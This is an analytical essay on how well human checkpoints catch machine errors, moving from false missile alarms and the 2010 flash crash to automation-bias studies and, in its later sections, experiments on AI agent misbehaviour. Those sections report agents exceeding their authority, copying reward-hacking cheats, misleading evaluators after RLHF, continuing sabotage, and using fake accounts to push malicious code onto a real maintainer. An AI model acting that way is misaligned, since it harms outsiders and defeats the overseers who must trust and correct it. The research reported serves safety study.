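Human checks worked better during the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live displays of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of the night. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

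NORAD's staff initially believed the false alarm, concluding eight minutes after the missiles appeared on their screens that an ["attack was underway"](National Security Archive).

The fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the failure.

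The next alarms had a simpler cause, a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts reporting that 000 missiles were on their way. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give the officers' three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. For missiles launched from submarines, each post received data directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, so the officers could compare the two. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado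 in 2003 had no second source of this kind.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that his decision was partly an educated guess. His briefings had led him to expect a massive attack, and ground radar showed nothing.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was luck. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly evaluated the machines' mistake. But they also noticed confusion after the officers had recognised the error, and asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with false data. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the same alarms could have ended worse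 during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, also finds evidence that the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and instead credits the prudence of the people in charge.

Petrov probably did not single-handedly prevent a nuclear war, despite the popular story. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) points out that at least three layers of command stood above him and argues that Soviet leaders would not have launched missiles before nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. It also praises his decision and accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm.

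Four harmless alarms are also a small sample. Even if each had carried a 50 per cent chance of disaster, all four would have passed safely one time in 16. How the systems worked is stronger evidence. In 1980 officers had independent sensors and a few minutes to compare them, and no weapon would fire unless they acted. They were lucky that the chip indicated such an implausible attack, but a more plausible one would still have conflicted with the satellites and radars. Petrov had less information, so his success depended more on his judgement, and perhaps on the chance that he was on duty that night.

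### A five-second pause in trading

Some processes move too fast for a person to notice a problem, understand it and intervene, as Petrov did. For example, during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), an exchange executive.

During the 2010 flash crash, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., after detecting that further orders could push the price down too far. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The program whose large sale had contributed to the fall kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but by then the market was rising. The official report, extracted on Misunderstood Finance (2010), concluded that a pause gives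 traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset.

The effective check was therefore a simple machine, which worked without information about who was selling or why. People still mattered, because they had written the rule years earlier and some used the pause to decide what to buy. The pause applied only to the E-Mini, so it did not protect the whole market. Many individual shares went on falling, and some briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

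The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though we can't tell from a single afternoon how far prices would have fallen without it. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with leading to the recovery, but CME owns the exchange. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news were driving the market.

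### Cars without drivers

Driverless cars raise the possibility that removing the person from a dangerous process may make it safer. The best evidence concerns Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driving, with nobody behind the wheel, against human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and places. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less frequent, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

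Waymo conducted that study itself, but an independent one had similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81 per cent lower. Waymo's own more recent figures look better still, with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers.

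The comparison is inexact for several reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a collision. The samples for individual cities are also small. Of the 736 reported crashes, IIHS judged only 22 per cent serious enough to report to the police, and 64 happened in autonomous mode, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo's crash rate was 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that crash rates also leave out other harms, such as blocking emergency vehicles or passing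 stopped school buses.

These studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, rather than with the same cars under human supervision, which is what a human checkpoint would mean here. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates how such supervision can fail. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and could have braked, but was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed this distraction and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent operators from growing complacent.

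People still have a role in Waymo's operations. They choose where the cars may go, test new software and respond remotely when a car signals for guidance, and regulators can suspend the company's permits. The evidence suggests that where Waymo operates, these arrangements and a capable driving system together protect people better than an ordinary driver does. A less capable system under the same arrangements would crash more often, so safety depends on capability as well as checks.

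### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The distracted operator in Tempe was doing a job that psychologists had studied for decades. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always right.

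The aid failed six times to mention something that required a response. Students who had the aid responded only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the instruments. Six other times, the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, and students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time. Failing to respond is an *omission error*, and following the wrong advice is a *commission error*. The instruments showed students the information they needed to avoid both.

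In a later experiment by the same group, pairs made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone. Training that warned participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In another of the group's experiments, participants made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Experts make mistakes similar to those of students in a simulator, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per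 cent. Expertise helped, but even the experts accepted many errors that they would probably have avoided working alone.

Reviewers in these experiments see far more errors than they would when checking a good system, so they may catch a larger share than they would in practice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Errors also become rarer as a system improves, so this result supports the assumption that the catch rate can fall even if reviewers are as conscientious as before.

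Reviewers do better in some real workplaces. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A program gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling the program required a supervisor's approval. They had read the allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the score. Michigan's investigators, by contrast, often started from the program's calculation of a person's wages.

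### When a person and an AI system decide together

A reviewer can also make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall was small, at −0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

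Within this average, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually reduced performance when the AI was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The people who knew about birds could apparently tell when to trust the AI.

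The arithmetic explains why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose that a system is right with probability *a*, a reviewer corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers, and the reviewer spoils a share *w* of its right ones. The accuracy after review is:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *aw*

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *aw*, where *a* is the system's accuracy, *r* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. For example, a reviewer might correct 60 per cent of wrong answers and spoil 2 per cent of right ones. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, review raises its accuracy to 94.2 per cent. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers its accuracy to about 97.6 per cent, because in 10,000 decisions the reviewer would correct 60 mistakes and introduce 198.

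A reviewer can make a system safer while making it less accurate, however. If each of the 60 mistakes would have destroyed a database, and the 198 only delay a harmless change until the next morning, the reviewer is well worth having. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis did not weigh errors by their consequences. They also predate most of today's AI, and only about a tenth of the results concerned creating something, such as a text. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better at those tasks than at making decisions. The meta-analysis is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer adds to a current system. It is better evidence for the general point that people help when they have knowledge the machine lacks and can tell when that knowledge matters.

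### Reviewing what language models write

A language model gives reasons for its answers, which might help a reviewer find mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they could ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent, and the others averaged 85 per cent. The course was not enough to protect them, though the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

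When the advice is mostly good, doctors benefit from it. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The results of both trials are what we would expect if people tend to accept what a model tells them, since they would then do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong. An effective reviewer would have to do well in both situations.

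Human checks are difficult partly because developers train models on people's approval, so a model will keep the mistakes its reviewers can't recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers before and after such training. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for computer programs. The researchers had not asked the model to deceive anyone, but it learned to write programs that passed simple tests and were hard to read.

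In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it, presumably because finding an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it.

Reviewers also need skills they may lose, or never acquire, if a model does the work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The trial covered a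 single short session with mostly junior developers, so it can't show how years of such work would affect an expert.

People can even fail to benefit from a model that has the right answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than those who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and some did not pick the right suggestion from several.

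Having a machine check a person's work may work better than the reverse. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that read their notes during the visit and showed a red or yellow warning if it found a likely problem. The clinicians still made every decision. Those with the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. A machine reviewer does not get bored, although clinicians can still ignore its warnings.

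### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Associated Press' *State apologizes for fraud fiasco, wants to reduce penalties* (2017) reports that after the MiDAS scandal, Michigan passed a law forbidding fraud findings without human verification. The agency had already stopped letting the computer decide alone. That was a clear improvement, but the agency's own review later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that investigators had handled. A law that only requires a person to take part would also have allowed those findings.

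In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit decisions made only by a computer, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three kinds assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

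Green's second objection is that such policies can do harm. They reassure people without making them much safer, so an agency can introduce an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by promising that a person will review its output. If the algorithm then makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer, who may have had two minutes to decide and no useful information.

Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public and its representatives could then reject the plan. This puts a checkpoint before the algorithm is used, when people have months to examine it. It would probably have helped in Michigan, where a trial on a few hundred old cases could have exposed the wage-averaging rule. But it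 also relies on people. Knight Capital's compliance staff had time to review their controls before the firm's trading disaster but did little more than list them.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept much of the criticism but argue that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. One reviewer may be there to correct errors, another to explain a decision to the person affected, and a third to slow the process down. Each job needs different training, information and time. A reviewer can explain a refusal of benefits well without ever detecting a statistical error, so an experiment on error detection does not show that this reviewer is useless. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, such as causal power and suitable intentions, also let a regulator check what a particular overseer lacks.

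Experiments also suggest that the design of the review matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) found in a study of 199 people that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to stop and think first, for example by making their own decision before seeing the advice. Participants also liked these designs least, which may tempt a company to remove them. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with AI help. The AI's explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze, and otherwise had little effect.

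Another approach is to give reviewers fewer cases and more time for the important ones. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that did this with about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every X-ray. In the trial's AI group, a program rated the risk, one radiologist read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant increase in false alarms. They also saw the program's risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, so the better result did not come only from the division of labour. The trial still shows that the automation bias in Dratsch's experiment need not outweigh the benefits when the AI is accurate and the procedure suits it.

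With any of these designs, the catch rate still needs to be measured where people will rely on it. Airports do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and recording how many the screeners find. This also makes threats seem less rare, which should help keep screeners alert. An office that reviews an AI system's decisions could plant known errors in the same way. This would give a fair measure of how well its staff catch those kinds of error, but not of how well they catch kinds that nobody thought to plant.

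## Experiments on AI systems: capability, authority and misbehaviour

Researchers can measure how often an AI system attempts something harmful, as well as how often a check catches it. They give models the same tasks many times and count the harmful attempts. These experiments help show whether more capable models misbehave more or less often, and how much their behaviour depends on the authority and setting people give them.

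### Consistent and erratic errors

Bostrom and MIRI worry about a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal. To find out whether models fail this way, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to a model at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time makes a consistent error, which statisticians call *bias*. If its answers scatter, the error is erratic, and they call it *variance*. Together they make up the total:

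error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the errors are consistent and 1 if they are all erratic.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all much weaker than today's best models. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software and responded to questions about AI risk, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The longer a model reasoned, the more erratic its errors were. Hard questions take longer, which explains some of this, but the pattern also held when a model answered the same question repeatedly.

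Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

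Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. For example, a small model might have a total error of 10, of which 5 is variance, and a larger model a total error of 4, of which 3 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although the larger model has less bias and less variance. The tasks also had correct answers that matched what developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong target, as when training on people's approval taught a model to mislead its evaluators.

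Erratic errors are easier to catch than consistent ones, because running the model again and comparing the answers can reveal them. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Repeated runs are of little use after an action that cannot be undone, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a database.

### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

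*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years, up to mid-2026. The research team includes both people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

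They used 12 measures to assess agents' consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety. One measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Larger models were usually more robust and judged their own chances better, but they were often less consistent than smaller ones. The consistency formula may partly explain this, because an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, while a better one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The better model may still be harder to manage, since people are more likely to rely on it than on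 an agent that always fails.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because averaging can obscure a rare disaster. The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The evidence is modest, since there were only 26 customer-service tasks and an AI model judged the violations, but it runs against the idea that more capable models misbehave more.

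### Larger models and newer models

Other studies have found evidence on both sides. *AM-Bench* (2026) places agents in scenarios where they could act against their employer's interests or instructions. The smallest GPT-5.4 model misbehaved in 18.5 per cent of cases, the middle one in 14.3 per cent and the largest in 12.5 per cent. The order was the same when the scenario offered only an opportunity to misbehave. Choosing the smallest model as a precaution would have made misbehaviour more likely in these scenarios.

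*No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents follow useful instructions they come across during a task and ignore irrelevant ones. GPT-5.5 was the most capable model but did comparatively badly at this, while Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well as its capability would suggest. Many agents followed both kinds of instruction.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously began sabotaging safety research in its tests. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

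Size may matter less than training. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a record in which they appeared to have already started misbehaving. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to continue in about 91 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a larger but slightly older model. Across all the models, release date predicted behaviour better than size did. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists conflicting findings on size from earlier research. Among models that had not yet been trained to be helpful, the largest did worst on one test of truthfulness. In another study, a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers made larger models more accurate on the same test.

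These results make it hard to defend a general rule that misbehaviour rises or falls with capability. They also show why simple comparisons between models can mislead, because a newer model is usually more capable but its developers have also changed its safety training. Either change could explain a difference in behaviour.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can finish its task and still do something its user never allowed. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

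Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, built 286 tasks of this kind from 44 documented cases for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three *harnesses*. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations.

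The overall rate of overstepping was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as at high effort (19.1 per cent). Combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep more or less often. This is weak evidence about capability because three of the four models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, leaving little difference between them to study.

The setting had clearer effects. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 per cent of runs with two of the harnesses and 19 per cent with the third. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs when someone had planted a malicious instruction, and in 23.5 per cent under ordinary pressures. Training agents to resist obvious attacks may therefore do little to stop them from overstepping to finish a task.

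Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to consult the user, so the tasks that prompted a question may have differed in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues based their tasks on cases where agents had already gone wrong, so their results don't support their suggestion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. However, they counted only the violations they had specified beforehand, so they may have missed some within those tasks. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the study measures what agents tend to do with wide permissions. A company that limited those permissions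 could have prevented many of the violations.

However good its judgement, an agent also needs to find out what it may do before it acts. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, nearly all agents looked something up first, but often not the relevant policy. When agents lacked authority, they did harm before they had enough evidence in 32.8 per cent of runs. The figures for OpenAI's Astra and Sol, which usually read the policy first, were 7.2 and 9.7 per cent. In runs where agents had gathered enough evidence, the four strongest configurations decided correctly at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 60 per cent for the Doubao-Seed models.

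*Visual Authority Drift* (2026) changed only the screen on which an agent chose how much access to grant. With a neutral screen, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose the right level in 72 per cent of tasks. When the broadest option was prominent and already selected, the model chose correctly in only 12 per cent, although it completed every task. When the screen favoured the narrowest option, the model chose correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. Its capability was the same throughout, so a designer could make it look careful or reckless by changing a default.

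### Cheating that spreads

The behaviour of other agents is also part of an agent's setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for checking it contained a wrong answer, so an honest program would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

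Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work, where an automatic check labelled each piece accepted or rejected. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. For GPT-4.1, an older model, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent, so the effect did not require the latest capabilities.

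The agents cheated partly because some of them read that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without reading it. The automatic check failed to catch the cheating, and its approval encouraged more.

Cheating spread even when the check caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. In the simple model of harmful events, the number of attempts and the catch rate are separate quantities. In this experiment, however, what happened at the check affected later attempts, so the check would have worked better if the team had also hidden the rejected cheats from other agents.

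Honest agents could help if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record showed as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on their next problem, although in another experiment many agents carried their cheating over to a new task in the same conversation.

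Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues had found the opposite pattern between companies, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a broken test, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But Vaid kept the model the same and changed one feature of the record at a time, so the experiments are strong evidence that the setting can cause misbehaviour.

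### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI accidentally observed such misbehaviour outside a simulation. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

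Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

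AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to see what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible by permitted means. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without this mistake, so the mistake cannot fully explain its behaviour.

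This evidence supports both views of danger. Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than the other models in the same test, so the model mattered. But none of them could have reached the maintainer without internet access. The maintainer was an effective human checkpoint, with the authority to refuse the code and enough information to distrust it. AISI's security staff also noticed unusual data transfers and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, though the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. In its later account, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

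### The replays

In October, AISI published replays of the incident in a simulation with no internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned models to the point just before the attack. Models continue long tasks from a summary of earlier work, and the researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

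With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25, but a written rule that fails 12 per cent of the time is not reliable enough to protect a real project.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

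| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
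| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable, as did Anthropic's up to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 made no attempts, but mostly because of practical obstacles, so its perfect score is not good evidence of restraint. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome those obstacles. This supports the weak capability claim, that capability limits how much harm a system can do.

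Anthropic's later models are an exception to the pattern because they almost never attacked. Better training could explain this, but so could *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 per cent of runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the result to better training.

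Awareness of being tested can also bias a test the other way, making a model look more dangerous. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results from its tools as fake, and it might attack less if it treated the target as real. Such statements do little to excuse an attack, however, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. The reasons it gave were often bad, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, and always supported continuing the task.

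### What a laboratory scenario can show

A laboratory scenario can show what a model can and will do under particular conditions. If researchers change only one condition, they can also show that condition's effect, which is why AISI's replays and Vaid's experiments are convincing. Neither can show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, where most tasks have a permitted solution and developers' safeguards are usually on.

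A perfect score also does not rule out rare attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, three for each scenario. If its true rate were one in 1,000 and the runs were independent, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. At that rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks would see about 1,000 attempts.

Models can't always tell tests from real life either. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite further cases with models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, whose agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be dangerous in ordinary use. So would a model that misbehaves only in simulations, because it could mistake a real system for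 a simulation.

Capability, training and setting usually change together. Developers retrain a model when they make it more capable, and a more capable model is often better at recognising when it is being tested. Outside the laboratory, its permissions and supervision may change too. If the new model causes more harm, any of these changes could be responsible.

### A design that would separate the causes

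Researchers could separate the effect of intelligence from that of a missing human checkpoint by running several models under every combination of several permission and review levels. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Propensity Inference*, testing 23 models in 11 environments and varying 12 features of the setting, half of which should matter to a system that reasons strategically. The strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the unsanctioned behaviour, and the influence of the strategic features did not change as models became more capable. The study found some evidence that more capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between goals. But the 12 features did not systematically vary permissions and human review, so the study can't settle the dispute about checkpoints.

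A fuller design would test a smaller and a larger model, each in two versions with different safety training, to separate the effect of capability from the effect of training. All four would do the same office tasks at each of three levels of permission: only reading files, also changing files that staff can restore, and also permanently deleting files and sending messages that can't be recalled.

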